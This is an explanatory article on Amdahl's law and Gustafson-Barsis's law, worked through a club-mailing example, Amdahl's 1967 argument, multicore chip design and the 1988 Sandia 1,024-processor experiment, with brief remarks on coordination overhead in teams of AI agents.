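# Amdahl's Law and Gustafson-Barsis's Law: Do Serial Bottlenecks Limit the Gains from Adding Parallel Resources?

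## Speedup and the ways to spend extra resources

Parallel computing splits a calculation among many processors that run at the same time. Amdahl's law and Gustafson-Barsis's law are formulas that estimate how much faster those processors get through work than one processor would. The first is based on Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument that part of a job has to run in sequence, which caps the gain from extra processors. Gustafson (1988) replied in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that people usually run bigger jobs on bigger machines, so the sequential part matters less. He credited the second formula to E. Barsis, a colleague at Sandia National Laboratories.

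The arithmetic applies to more than computers. The "processors" can be clerks, programmers or AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks), and the vocabulary is easier to learn from a job that doesn't involve a computer.

### A mailing with ten people

A club wants to post 300 invitations. One person needs 40 minutes to write the letter, then one minute per invitation to fold a copy and address the envelope, then 20 minutes to drive them all to the post office. Working alone, that person finishes in 360 minutes.

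The writing and the driving are serial work. Extra workers cannot shorten them because their steps must wait for one another. Nobody can fill an envelope until the letter is written, and the car cannot leave until the last envelope is ready. Filling the envelopes is parallel work, which helpers can divide and do at the same time. With ten people (N = 10), the envelopes take 30 minutes instead of 300, and the whole job takes 90 minutes.

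Speedup is the rate of work with the added resources divided by the rate without them. The job here is the same in both cases, so the speedup from using ten people instead of one is 360/90, or 4.

Textbooks often define speedup as the time a job takes on one processor divided by the time it takes on many. Sun and Gustafson (1991), in *Toward A Better Parallel Performance Metric*, argued that speedup is properly a ratio of speeds. The two definitions agree as long as the job stays the same. If the job grows with the number of processors, the ratio of times compares two different jobs, and only the ratio of speeds still makes sense.

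Their paper also warns that the traditional measure makes slow processors look better. If everyone in the club were clumsy and needed two minutes per envelope, one person would take 660 minutes and ten people would take 120, a speedup of 5.5. That is a higher speedup than the original club's, but the job finishes half an hour later. Speedup measures how well a job spreads over workers, so a reader who wants to know when the job will be done also needs the time.

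### The critical path

The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another. In the mailing, those steps are writing the letter, filling a single envelope and driving to the post office, which together take 61 minutes. D is the length of the critical path, and W is the total work, here 360 minutes.

Given these two numbers, the finishing time is at least the larger of W/N and D. N people can do at most N minutes of work in each minute, so the job takes at least W/N. It also takes at least D, because no crew, however large, can get through the chain faster. Leiserson explains this second limit in *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?* An unlimited crew could always imitate a crew of N by leaving everyone else idle, so a crew of N cannot beat it.

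With ten people, W/N is 36 minutes and D is 61, so the floor is 61 minutes. The greatest speedup that any number of workers could reach is W/D, here about 5.9. With six or more people, the floor is the length of the critical path, so adding more people doesn't lower it.

The actual time of 90 minutes is well above the floor because nine of the ten people have nothing to do during the hour of writing and driving. Shun (2018), in *Races and Parallelism*, a lecture for an MIT course, proves that a job takes at most W/N + D if nobody stands idle while a task is ready. In any given minute, either all N workers are busy or someone is idle because every task that could proceed is already proceeding. The first case can last at most W/N minutes in total. The second can last at most D minutes, because each such minute shortens the longest remaining chain by one minute. For the mailing, the sum is 97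 minutes. Since neither W/N nor D can exceed the best possible time, a crew that never leaves anyone idle while a task is ready takes at most twice as long as the best schedule.

The serial share of a job can greatly overstate the possible speedup when the rest of the job does not split cleanly. In the mailing, the serial share is 60 minutes out of 360, or one sixth, which caps the speedup at 6, close to the 5.9 calculated from the chain above. Now suppose the addresses are in two bound registers of 150 names each, and only one helper at a time can copy from a register. The writing and driving are still the only steps that nothing else can overlap, so the serial share is still one sixth. But the longest chain now runs through 150 envelopes and lasts 210 minutes, so the speedup cannot exceed 1.7, and a third helper would not shorten the job.

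Shun's own example has the same structure, with 18 steps of equal length, 3 of them strictly serial. The longest chain has 9 steps, so the speedup limit is 2, not the 6 that the serial share suggests. Leiserson treats Amdahl's formula as the special case in which a job consists of one serial part and one perfectly divisible part, and he remarks that few programs divide so simply.

The floor also assumes that organising help takes no time or effort. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports a test on AI agents that varied which subtasks had to wait for others and assigned the subtasks in advance to keep coordination simple. Teams gained most when the subtasks were independent and almost nothing when each had to wait for the previous one. Even on the highly parallel tasks, the speedup stayed significantly below the limit from Amdahl's formula. *SquidAgent* (2026) describes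 two kinds of extra work that a single agent avoids. The team must plan the split and have each worker rediscover the shared background, and it must then repair conflicts between pieces that the workers produced separately. Together these can make a team slower than a single agent. So W/N and D are lower limits on the finishing time, but they poorly predict how long a real team will take.

### Finishing sooner and finishing more

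All of this concerns one job. Someone who runs many jobs may care more about how many finish in a day than about when any one of them finishes. *Response time* is the time from a job's start to its completion, and *throughput* is the number of jobs completed per unit of time.

Patterson and Hennessy's textbook chapter *Computer Abstractions and Technology* uses airliners to illustrate the difference between response time and throughput. Concorde carried 132 passengers at 1,350 miles per hour, and a Boeing 747 carries 470 at 610. Concorde got a single traveller across the ocean sooner, but the 747 has the higher throughput, measured as passengers multiplied by speed (286,700 against 178,200). The chapter then considers a computer system that gives each processor a separate task. Adding processors raises throughput but doesn't make any single task run faster. However, if tasks were queuing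 for a free processor, the extra processors also shorten the wait.

For some work, throughput, the number of jobs completed over a period, matters more than how soon any one job finishes. In HPCwire's *High Throughput Computing* (1997), Miron Livny, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, describes a chip maker with about three months to run as many simulations as possible before a product goes to market. He contrasts this with weather forecasting, where a forecast is worthless if it arrives after the weather. Livny led Condor, a system that found idle workstations and ran other people's jobs on them. One of its users regularly submitted 2,000 jobs with a single keystroke.

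High throughput does not guarantee a short response time for a single job. In a slide for the Open Science Grid, a network that shares computing among research institutions, Livny distinguishes 100,000 hours on one job from one hour on each of 100,000 jobs. Both take the same number of processor-hours, but if the single job is a long chain of steps that must run in order, 100,000 processors will not finish it in an hour.

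### Four uses of added resources

Nine more people turn up to help the club. There are at least four things it could do with them.

| Use | With ten people | One person alone | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same job sooner | 300 invitations in 90 minutes | 6 hours | 4 |
| A larger version of the same job | 3,000 invitations in 6 hours | 51 hours | 8.5 |
| More separate jobs at once | Ten clubs' mailings of 300, all in 6 hours | 60 hours | 10 |
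| A kind of job that was out of reach | 3,000 flood warnings between noon and the 6 p.m. post | Would not try | 8.5 on paper |

The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) similarly separates *capability* computing, which puts the whole machine on one problem, from *capacity* computing, which typically runs several smaller jobs side by side. Capability computing includes solving a problem in less time (the table's first row), solving a larger problem (the second), and solving one that nobody could otherwise finish in a reasonable period (the fourth). Capacity computing is the third row. A machine or network that suits one of these uses may be poor at another. SETI@home spread a search for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence over computers linked by the internet, and together they sustained more work on that search than any single supercomputer could have. The same network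 would have done very little on a weather simulation, whose parts must keep exchanging results.

Gustafson's formula applies only to a larger version of the same job. His examples were physical simulations, whose users can refine the grid or add time steps until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. The run time stays constant and the problem grows. In the mailing, this is the row with 3,000 invitations. Its speedup is higher than the first row's because the same hour of writing and driving serves ten times as many envelopes.

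People often cite Gustafson's law for the broader claim that extra resources open new problems, usually meaning separate jobs or a kind of job that was out of reach. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, reads the law as advice to use agents on more routine problems in the same time. That sounds more like ten clubs' mailings than one enormous mailing. Ten separate mailings contain ten hours of writing and driving, but those hours run in parallel, so no serial part limits the total and the speedup is a full 10. A bottleneck appears only if the jobs share a step. If ten letters are finished at the same time and one secretary must spend 15 minutes approving each, the tenth comes back two and a half hours later.

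The speedup formula is even less suited to jobs that were previously impractical. Patterson and Hennessy write that each tenfold improvement in the cost of computing makes some previously uneconomic applications practical, and they doubt that anyone would have considered the Human Genome Project had computers cost 10 to 100 times more. (They mean cheaper computing in general, of which extra processors are only one source.) Calculating a speedup for such a project requires comparing it with a one-processor run that nobody would have started. Gustafson labels this run "hypothetical" in his diagram. One can still calculate the speedup, as for the flood warnings, but it doesn't measure the actual benefit, which is that the warnings arrive at all.

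A job that extra resources have only just made feasible still has its own critical path. If the last post left at half past twelve and the steps needed to prepare the flood warnings could not be finished by then, no number of helpers could get the warnings into that post. Gustafson's formula gives no reason to expect otherwise. The case for spending extra resources on new problems has to rest on what those problems are worth and on how their steps depend on one another.

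### Three questions for any case

Speedup depends on whether the job is fixed, as when the club wants its 300 invitations out as early as possible, or the time is fixed, as when it has six hours and wants to reach as many people as it can. The same ten people can give a speedup of 4 in the first case and 8.5 in the second.

As resources grow, either the size of one job or the number of jobs can grow with them. Switching from one to the other partway through an argument changes its subject.

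Gustafson assumed, "as a first approximation", that the serial part does not grow with the problem. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) singles this out as the important assumption behind the formula, though the serial part may grow if it does so slowly enough to ignore. The example of 3,000 invitations relied on this assumption, because the table allowed for only one letter and one drive. If the car holds only 300 envelopes and makes its ten trips one after another once everything is ready, the driving takes 200 minutes and the speedup drops from 8.5 to 6.

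Serial work can also grow with the number of workers, even when the job does not change. If the organiser of the original mailing spends two minutes briefing each of the others, one at a time, before anybody touches an envelope, ten people need 108 minutes for the 300 invitations. Twelve people need 107 minutes, the club's shortest possible time. With 151 people, the briefings alone take five hours and the whole job takes 362 minutes, two minutes longer than one person would need.

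## Amdahl's 1967 argument against many processors

Gene Amdahl, the IBM designer behind the System/360 mainframes, spoke at a computer conference in Atlantic City in April 1967. IBM had asked him to compare a very fast single processor with the ILLIAC IV, Daniel Slotnick's planned machine in which many arithmetic units would execute one stream of instructions. The printed version, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, is three pages long and contains no equation. Amdahl argues in it from program statistics, the irregularity of physical problems and the price of hardware, and the formula now called Amdahl's law covers only part of this argument.

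### Housekeeping and the cap of five to seven

Amdahl first considered "data management housekeeping", the instructions that move data around and manage the system. He reported that housekeeping had made up about 40% of the instructions executed in production runs for some ten years. He thought a machine dedicated to a single purpose might halve this share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its original level. Since this work appeared to be sequential, he concluded that it would limit throughput to between five and seven times the sequential rate.

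Amdahl's arithmetic roughly holds. Suppose a job has 100 instructions, 40 of them housekeeping, and parallel hardware reduces the time for the other 60 to nothing. Halving the housekeeping leaves 20 instructions, so the job runs 5 times as fast. Cutting it to a third leaves 13.3, for a speedup of 7.5. If the housekeeping isn't reduced, the speedup is at most 2.5.

Some of that gain doesn't come from parallel hardware, because a single processor with less housekeeping would also finish the job in 80 instructions instead of 100. The maximum speedup over that improved single processor is 4 in the first case and 5.5 in the second, so Amdahl's range favored his opponents' case.

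He added that the cap would hold even if a separate processor did the housekeeping. One processor could then prepare data while the other calculated. With 60 instructions of calculation for every 20 of housekeeping, a calculating processor three times as fast as the housekeeping processor would keep pace, and a faster one would sit idle some of the time. (The more optimistic case gives 4.5, where Amdahl wrote "three to four".) He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

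This argument has two weaknesses. Amdahl counted instructions, and the share that were housekeeping equals the one-processor serial fraction, s, only if housekeeping instructions take as long on average as the others. He also judged housekeeping to be sequential, but the paper does not test that claim.

Housekeeping's share of the work stayed nearly constant for ten years, while computers became much faster and people presumably ran larger jobs on them. If so, housekeeping grew in step with the jobs, contrary to Gustafson's assumption that the serial part does not grow with the job.

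### Irregular problems and three machines

A machine whose units all execute the same instruction works best when every point in a simulation needs the same calculation. Amdahl listed reasons why real problems are less uniform: boundaries are irregular, materials vary from place to place, and the calculation needed at a point may depend on conditions there. Even a rectangular grid has nine kinds of point (the interior, four edges and four corners) if each point interacts with its nearest neighbours. He estimated that these complications reduce a parallel machine's performance by a factor of roughly 3 to 10 compared with its performance on a simplified problem.

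He then compared three designs that used about the same amount of hardware:

- Machine A had 32 arithmetic units under a single instruction stream, much like the ILLIAC IV.
- Machine B had pipelined units, which begin one operation before finishing the last. It could overlap up to three operations on vectors (lists of numbers) of eight elements.
- Machine C had the same pipelined units, but it could start individual operations as quickly as B started operations on vector elements, so it depended less on neatly arranged data.

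Amdahl plotted their performance against the share of instructions that allowed parallelism. He expected real work to fall near a point with 25% housekeeping overhead, where 10% of the problem's operations had to run sequentially. Machine C was the fastest there and machine A the slowest.

### Two processors or one larger one

The price argument depends on Grosch's law, Herbert Grosch's 1953 rule of thumb that a computer's performance rises with the square of its cost. A machine that costs twice as much is four times as fast, so each calculation costs half as much. Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Grosch wrote that cutting the cost of a calculation to a tenth requires a machine a hundred times faster.

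Under this rule, doubling the hardware in a single computer gives four times the performance, or 2.0 units of performance per unit of hardware. Amdahl estimated that two processors with a shared memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one, because switches must connect both of them to the memory, and would deliver about 1.8 times the performance. He got the 1.8 by assuming that the processors would sometimes try to use the same memory at once, making half of all operations take a quarter longer. The average operation then takes 1.125 times as long, and 2 divided by 1.125 is 1.78. The two processors therefore deliver about 0.8 units of performance per unit of hardware, and the single large computer delivers about two and a half times as much.

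Amdahl conceded that someone would still have to work out how to use twice the hardware in one processor. He wrote that designers would already have removed the remaining bottlenecks if that had been easy. But he quoted the Rev. Adam Clayton Powell's "Keep the faith, baby!" and reassured readers that designers had overcome earlier bottlenecks.

As evidence, Amdahl cited *Changes in Computer Performance*, published in September 1966 by Kenneth Knight of Stanford. Knight estimated the speed and rental cost of 225 general-purpose computers introduced between 1944 and 1963. He calculated speed from instruction times, input and output delays, and memory size. He found no practical way to measure the effect of memory, so he asked 43 engineers, programmers and other knowledgeable people for their opinions. He found that computing power within any one year rose approximately with the square of system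 cost.

### The formula and its ceiling

The formula did feature in the talk, on HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl* (2015)'s account, a tribute by a friend. It takes only a few lines to derive. Let the job take one unit of time on one processor, with a share s spent on serial work. On N processors the serial work still takes s. The parallel work took 1 − s and now takes (1 − s)/N, if it divides evenly and each processor runs as fast as the original one. The job itself has not changed, so the speedup is the old time divided by the new:

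speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches its upper limit of 1/s. A job with 5% serial work can never run more than 20 times as fast, however many processors it uses.

The derivation assumes that at any moment either one processor is busy or all of them are. In *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law*, Amdahl (2007) described this assumption as a concession to the ILLIAC IV, because it counts every unit as doing useful work whenever there is any parallelism. The derivation therefore gives an upper limit on performance.

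At his expected operating point, the two percentages add up to 35% serial work. Machine A's 32 units would run 2.7 times as fast as one unit, and an unlimited number would run only 2.9 times as fast. HPCwire reports that the talk put operating-system overhead at 25 to 45% and predicted a two- to fourfold speedup for an ILLIAC IV with 64 processors. The formula gives a speedup of 3.8 at 25% and 2.2 at 45%.

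(The details of the talk are uncertain. Amdahl wrote in 2007 of 16 arithmetic units, and he had neither published nor kept the original figures. His redrawn set includes Slotnick's eventual goal of 256 units, with parallel work reaching 99.44%, the purity once claimed for Ivory soap. The formula gives a speedup of 105 there.)

Much smaller serial fractions than Amdahl's still leave a low ceiling:

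| Processors (N) | s = 5% | s = 1% | s = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 50.3 | 66.9 |
| 1,024 | 19.6 | 91.2 | 167.5 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 99.0 | 196.1 |
| Ceiling, 1/s | 20 | 100 | 200 |

With ten processors, the columns hardly differ. With 10,000, halving the serial work from 1% to 0.5% nearly doubles the speedup. A job reaches half its maximum speedup when the parallel work takes as long as the serial work, so adding more processors after that can at most double its speed. For s = 1%, the job reaches that point at 99 processors.

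*The Efficiency of Parallel Processing* (1983), an article in the magazine *Los Alamos Science*, works out how sensitive the formula is when a job is almost entirely parallel. A very small serial share reduces the speedup by an amount that grows roughly with the square of the number of processors. A serial share of 1% lowers the speedup from 16 to 13.9 on 16 processors, but from 1,024 to 91 on 1,024 processors. A programmer with a large machine therefore has to examine the whole program, because an overlooked serial section that hardly mattered on 16 processors can waste most of the machine's capacity.

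The article attributes the model to Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation and doesn't call it Amdahl's law. HPCwire, however, credits Ware with coining that name in a report about three years after the talk. Amdahl said he never used the name himself.

### Speeding up any one part

Nothing in the derivation requires the improved part to be parallel, or the improvement to come from extra processors. If a share f of the running time becomes k times faster and the rest stays as it was,

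speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Setting f to 1 − s and k to N gives the first formula. If a program spends 75% of its time in one function, making that function infinitely fast speeds up the program only fourfold. When several parts improve at once, one finds the overall speedup by dividing each part's share of the time by its own factor, adding the results, and taking the reciprocal.

The general form also shows which part of a job to speed up next. With ten people, the club's mailing took 90 minutes, of which 60 went on writing and driving. Ten more people would halve the time spent filling envelopes and bring the total to 75 minutes, while halving the writing and driving time instead would bring it to 60. When one person did the whole job, the envelopes were the better target because they took 300 of the 360 minutes, but sharing them among ten people had cut that to 30.

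### What lasted and what did not

The bound has lasted because it follows from arithmetic. It applies to any fixed job for which s is known, provided that the added processors are no faster than the first. The dispute in 1967 was over the value of s. Amdahl recalled that nobody challenged the formula, but that some listeners thought his range for the parallel share of the work, which went only up to 50%, was a bit low.

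Amdahl based his estimate on the programs and operating systems of the time, and it described a machine with one instruction unit. He later heard of a computer that had supposedly disproved his law. Each of its processors had its own connection for loading programs and data, so control and data movement, which he had counted as sequential, could run in parallel. He replied that the law merely described the ILLIAC IV. The 1988 Sandia experiment, which answered a challenge from Alan Karp, used programs with serial fractions below 1%.

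HPCwire's tribute calls it a myth that Amdahl opposed parallel computing in principle. Amdahl told its author that he had never meant the argument to cover machines with separate memories and instruction streams, and he later supported them.

Grosch's law rested on weaker evidence. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, Grosch recalled plotting a few points on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950, using costs for one-off machines that were "the wildest kind of guesswork". He still defended the law but admitted that it had fitted later computers partly because manufacturers used it to set prices.

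Knight's data show large economies of scale, though performance did not reliably rise as the square of cost. Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) refitted the data. For commercial work up to 1961, the new exponent was 2.38, against Knight's 2.18. For scientific work it was 3.56, against his 1.92, a gap the author could not explain. For 1963 to 1967, the exponents in both analyses were between 2.5 and 3.1. Performance in those years therefore rose faster than the square of cost, which helped Amdahl's argument because large machines were an even better bargain than he supposed.

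That advantage was gone by the end of the 1980s. *Economies of scale in computing* found constant returns, meaning that twice the money bought about twice the computing. *Computer hardware performance* found no economies of scale among mainframes and large minicomputers from 1981 to 1985. *Grosch's law re-revisited*, however, found that the law seemed to hold among computers of similar size and power, though not between size groups. Cheap microprocessors then displaced the mainframes and minicomputers that the argument had been about.

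Amdahl's price comparison depends heavily on how performance scales with hardware. His two processors deliver 0.8 units of performance per unit of hardware. A single machine with twice the hardware delivers 2.0 under Grosch's law and 1.0 under constant returns, so it wins in both cases, but by much less in the second. If performance rises only with the square root of the hardware, the single machine delivers 0.7 and the pair is the better buy.

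### Why a faster serial part pays

Chip designers were close to that last case in the mid-2000s, when extra circuitry was adding less and less to the speed of a single processor. They began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. In 2008, Hill and Marty used the formula in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* to study how large those cores should be.

Their model gives a chip a fixed area, measured in units. One unit makes a basic core with a speed of 1. A designer can merge r units into a larger core that runs √r times as fast, so a core with four times the area is only twice as fast. Merging therefore wastes area on parallel work, which four separate cores would do twice as fast as the large one. But it speeds up serial work, which can use only one of the separate cores at a time.

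Suppose the chip has 256 units and 97.5% of the work is parallel, so that s is 2.5%. The model then gives these speedups over one basic core:

| Design | Speed on serial work | Speed on parallel work | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 cores of 1 unit | 1 | 256 | 35 |
| 32 cores of 8 units | 2.8 | 90.5 | 51 |
| 1 core of 64 units and 192 cores of 1 unit | 8 | 200 | 125 |
| 1 core of 256 units | 16 | 16 | 16 |

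The second row is about the best that equal cores can do. In the third, the large core runs the serial work alone and then joins the small cores for the parallel work. The running time is 0.025/8 + 0.975/200, or 0.008 of the original, which gives the speedup of 125. Compared with the first row, the serial work runs eight times faster, while parallel speed is a little over a fifth lower.

Mixing core sizes gains less on small chips. In Hill and Marty's table for 99% parallel work, the best equal-core and mixed designs tie at a speedup of 14 on a chip with 16 units. At 256 units, the best equal-core design reaches 80 and the best mixed design reaches 166. This is close to Amdahl's conclusion that parallel speed needs sequential speed to go with it, except that the fast sequential processor works alongside many small ones instead of replacing them.

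Chip space for work that cannot use more processors has to come from the space for work that can. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, studies a related trade-off between specialised circuits for work that gains little from further computing and programmable processors for work that keeps gaining. If 90% of the workload keeps gaining, the specialised circuits are worth the space only if they are more than ten times as efficient at their own work. At 95%, the threshold is twenty times. These thresholds are much higher than the one for Hill and Marty's large core, because Lu's model lets the remaining work use the whole chip even without specialised circuits, whereas serial work in Hill and Marty's model leaves every core but one idle.

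In *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, Hill and Marty (2017) compared their earlier predictions with the chips that followed. Manufacturers did combine different kinds of core, and one AMD chip had four general-purpose cores and 512 graphics cores. Intel's Turbo mode raises the clock speed of one core while others are idle, which shifts power towards serial work without a permanently larger core. But Hill and Marty had underestimated how far electrical power would limit the number of cores. The MacBook Pro had two cores in 2006 and only four in 2017. Marty had met Amdahl soon after the original article appeared, and reported that Amdahl was not pleased with the turn to multicore chips.

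## The 1,024-processor experiment at Sandia in 1988

Amdahl's formula doesn't determine how small the serial fraction of a real program can be. That question became practical in 1984, when manufacturers announced the first commercial machines with hundreds or thousands of processors. Denning (1988), in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, recalls that these announcements revived the doubts of 1967. Practical programs have to read their inputs, load themselves into the machine, gather results and draw pictures, and it wasn't obvious that a thousand processors would speed up such programs much.

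### Karp's $100 and Bell's $1,000

In November 1985 Alan Karp, a scientist at IBM, attended a conference on parallel computing in Norfolk, Virginia. Speakers there discussed systems of 1,000, 4,000 and even a million processors, though nobody had yet shown good speedups on much smaller ones. Karp offered $100 to the first person to demonstrate a speedup of at least 200 on a general-purpose parallel computer, and he left the offer open until the end of 1995. Bell, Bailey and colleagues, in *A look back on 30 years of the Gordon Bell Prize*, recount that a reporter asked him why he was offering a prize. He said that he didn't think anyone could do it. The reporter then asked why it was only $100, and Karp replied, "Because somebody might." (In a talk that The Next Platform (2017) reported, he described the offer more kindly, as a way to encourage people to prove the worth of such machines.)

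By Amdahl's formula, a speedup of 200 on 1,024 processors requires a serial fraction of about 0.4%.

Karp required the contestant to run three different programs, each a complete application with all its input and output, of the kind a working scientist would run on a supercomputer. Programs that split into independent pieces did not count. The same problem had to run on one processor and on many, and the one-processor run had to use the best sequential method. Karp also thought it unfair to give the single processor too little memory, since he wanted to measure the benefit of extra processors, not extra memory. He conceded that nobody could be expected to build a processor with a huge memory just for the test.

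Gordon Bell, who then ran the computing directorate of the US National Science Foundation, liked the challenge but doubted that anyone would win it. He added $1,000 of his own money for the best speedup each year. Karp judged the first contest with Jack Dongarra and Ken Kennedy. Most entries achieved speedups between 2.5 and 16. A group from Yale, Bell Labs and Caltech reached 458 on a calculation of the forces between quarks, using 512 processors, but only 98 and 39 on its other two programs.

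Robert Benner, John Gustafson and Gary Montry of Sandia National Laboratories won both prizes, which they received in March 1988. Their managers had been about to cut off their funding. Dongarra, Karp and Kennedy wrote in *The Gordon Bell Awards for 1987* that they had expected the winning speedup to be 50 or less.

### The machine and the three programs

The Sandia team used an NCUBE/ten, a machine with 1,024 processors and no shared memory. Each processor had 512 kilobytes of its own memory and communicated with the others only by passing messages. The processors were wired as a *hypercube*, in which each processor has a ten-digit binary number and is connected to every processor whose number differs from its own in exactly one digit. Each processor therefore had ten direct neighbours, and a message could travel between any two processors in at most ten hops.

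Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988), in *Development of Parallel Methods For a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, describe the three programs:

- The wave program follows a sound wave across a flat surface as it strikes a rectangular barrier and scatters.
- The fluid program follows two layers of gas sliding past each other until the boundary between them rolls up into vortices.
- The beam program calculates how far a beam bends when it is fixed at one end and a force pushes on it.

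All three cover a region of space with a grid, and the team gave each processor one rectangular patch of it. A point's next value depends on the points around it, so a processor needs outside data only for the edge of its patch. It gets that data from the four processors that hold the adjoining patches.

Each processor was slow, performing around 0.1 million arithmetic operations per second, and slow processors make a high speedup easier to reach. In another entry in the same contest, Paul Fischer of MIT got a speedup of 7.2 on 32 processors with their fast vector hardware switched on and 16 with it switched off, although the second job took almost 100 times as long. The Sandia machine was still fast enough to be useful, sustaining between 69 and 132 million operations per second on the largest jobs. A Cray supercomputer in the contest ran an ocean model at 450 million operations per second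 on four processors, so 1,024 NCUBE processors did roughly the work of one Cray processor.

### Cutting the cost of loading and messages

Starting a message took 0.35 milliseconds, long enough for a processor to do 23 to 50 arithmetic operations. Gustafson and his colleagues estimated how this delay would affect a job just large enough to fill one processor's memory if it were split among 1,024 processors. Such a job has about 50,000 variables, so each processor would get about 50. Updating them would take 6 milliseconds, and exchanging data with neighbouring processors would then take about 4, so messages would take up about 40% of the time.

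The team reduced the communication overhead in several ways. It arranged the data so that one long message could replace many short ones, which cut the fluid program's exchanges from more than 400 per time step to 48. Each processor sent all four of its messages before reading any, so the transfers overlapped and the incoming data had usually arrived by the time it was needed. The team also rewrote the Fortran routine that collects the edge values in assembly language, making it 11 times as fast. That change alone raised the speedup on a fixed-size job by as much as 20%.

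Loading the program was the clearest case of serial work that grows with the number of processors, like the organiser's briefings in the club's mailing. If the host computer sends the program to each processor in turn, loading twice as many processors takes twice as long. Loading a 12,500-byte program onto 512 processors this way took 61 seconds. At that rate, loading 1,024 processors would take about two minutes, while the whole wave job eventually took 20 seconds on them. The team instead had each processor pass the program on as soon as it received it. The number of processors holding a copy then doubled every round, so doubling the size of the machine added only one round. Loading 512 processors this way took 1.33 seconds.

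The same trick works for numbers that depend on every patch. The fluid program, for example, must find the longest time step that is safe everywhere on the grid. Passing a running answer along a line of 1,024 processors would take about a thousand steps. Instead, each processor swapped answers with its ten neighbours in turn, and after ten swaps they all had the result. Every processor repeats arithmetic that one could have done alone, but this takes far less time than the waiting it avoids.

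So some of the serial work that had looked unavoidable resulted from the choice of method. The new methods still took longer on a larger machine, but the time grew with the logarithm of the number of processors.

### The fixed jobs

The figures the team entered in the contest came from problems of fixed size. For each program, the team took the largest problem that fit on one processor and ran it on 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 processors.

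| Program | One processor | 1,024 processors | Fixed-size speedup | Implied s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 3.5 hours | 20 seconds | 637 | 0.0006 |
| Fluid | 31 hours | 214 seconds | 519 | 0.001 |
| Beam | 4.5 hours | 32 seconds | 502 | 0.001 |

This alone was enough to win Karp's $100. A quarter of the machine would have been enough, since all three programs had speedups just over 200 on 256 processors. The result is consistent with Amdahl's formula, which allows a speedup of about 500 on 1,024 processors if the serial fraction is 0.001. It was surprising that practical programs could have such a small serial fraction.

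The team calculated the last column by putting the measured speedup into Amdahl's formula and solving for s. The result therefore includes every kind of loss, most of which isn't serial work in the ordinary sense. The wave job would have taken 12.5 seconds if the work had been divided perfectly, but it took 7.5 seconds longer. Processors work less efficiently through rows of 6 points than through rows of 192, which added 4.2 seconds. Messages added 2.6 seconds, and loading, input and output added 0.7.

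The value of s also depends on how long the job is. Even a trivial task took about two seconds on the full machine, because it had to load all the processors and send an answer back. The team therefore chose jobs that would keep one processor busy for 4 to 30 hours. If a job took two minutes on one processor, the same two seconds would have held the speedup below 60. Gustafson and colleagues say they kept to job sizes an engineer would choose for real work, which seems fair, but their serial fractions are for long jobs.

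### The enlarged jobs

In the second set of runs, each processor got a patch as large as the entire grid from the fixed-size job, so 1,024 processors worked on a grid with 1,024 times as many points.

| Program | One processor, one patch | 1,024 processors, 1,024 patches | Scaled speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 12,780 s | 12,824 s | 1,020 |
| Fluid | 111,098 s | 112,221 s | 1,009 |
| Beam (per 100 iterations) | 1,499.8 s | 1,501.7 s | 1,019 |

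The run times hardly change from one column to the next. Messages take up a smaller share of the time because a patch with sides 32 times as long has 1,024 times as many points to update but only 32 times as many edge points to send.

Gustafson's two-page note gives slightly different speedups: 1,020 for the wave, 1,016 for the fluid and 1,021 for the beam. These figures match 1,024 times the one-processor time divided by the 1,024-processor time, on runs that the contest judges also cite. The fluid runs used smaller patches. The longer paper also deducts the arithmetic that processors repeated to avoid sending messages, which slightly lowers the fluid and beam results.

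At this level of efficiency, the team noticed small losses that larger ones had hidden. The processors took longer to add numbers of very different sizes, such as 3.14 and 0.0003, than to add 3.14 and 3.15, so a processor whose patch had more of these sums fell slightly behind. Some runs on 256 or 1,024 processors were up to 10% slower than expected because a few faulty processors kept correcting memory errors or resending messages. Their answers were correct but late, and processors with adjoining patches had to wait for them.

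### Barsis's formula

Edwin Barsis's formula for these enlarged jobs starts from the run on the parallel machine. Let that run take one unit of time on N processors, of which a share s′ goes on serial work and the remaining 1 − s′ on parallel work. A single processor would need the same s′ for the serial work. It would have to do the parallel work of all N processors by itself, which would take N(1 − s′). The job is the same on both machines, so the speedup is the ratio of the two times:

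scaled speedup = s′ + N(1 − s′) = N + (1 − N)s′

For s′ = 0.4% and N = 1,024, the formula gives a speedup of 1,024 − 1,023 × 0.004, or 1,020. The speedup falls linearly, by about ten for each additional percentage point of serial time. Even with s′ at 10%, it would be 922.

Amdahl's formula takes the serial fraction of the time a job needs on one processor. The 0.4% is a fraction of the parallel run time, so putting it into the formula gives an incorrect speedup of 201. If the parallel run lasts 10,000 seconds, 40 of them serial, one processor would need about 10.2 million seconds for the same job, and the same 40 seconds would be 0.0004% of that. Gustafson's note, as printed, used the letter s for both fractions, which makes them easy to confuse.

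The formula describes a finished run without any assumption about how programs grow. Using it to predict the speedup on a larger machine with the same s′ assumes that the serial time stays the same while the parallel work grows in proportion to N.

### Do people hold the waiting time fixed?

Gustafson gave two reasons for using the formula this way. The first was that users enlarge the problem to fill the time they are willing to wait. He wrote that people run a fixed problem on different numbers of processors only for academic research. The second was that the serial part of a program barely grows as the problem gets larger, because loading, start-up, and input and output take roughly the same time.

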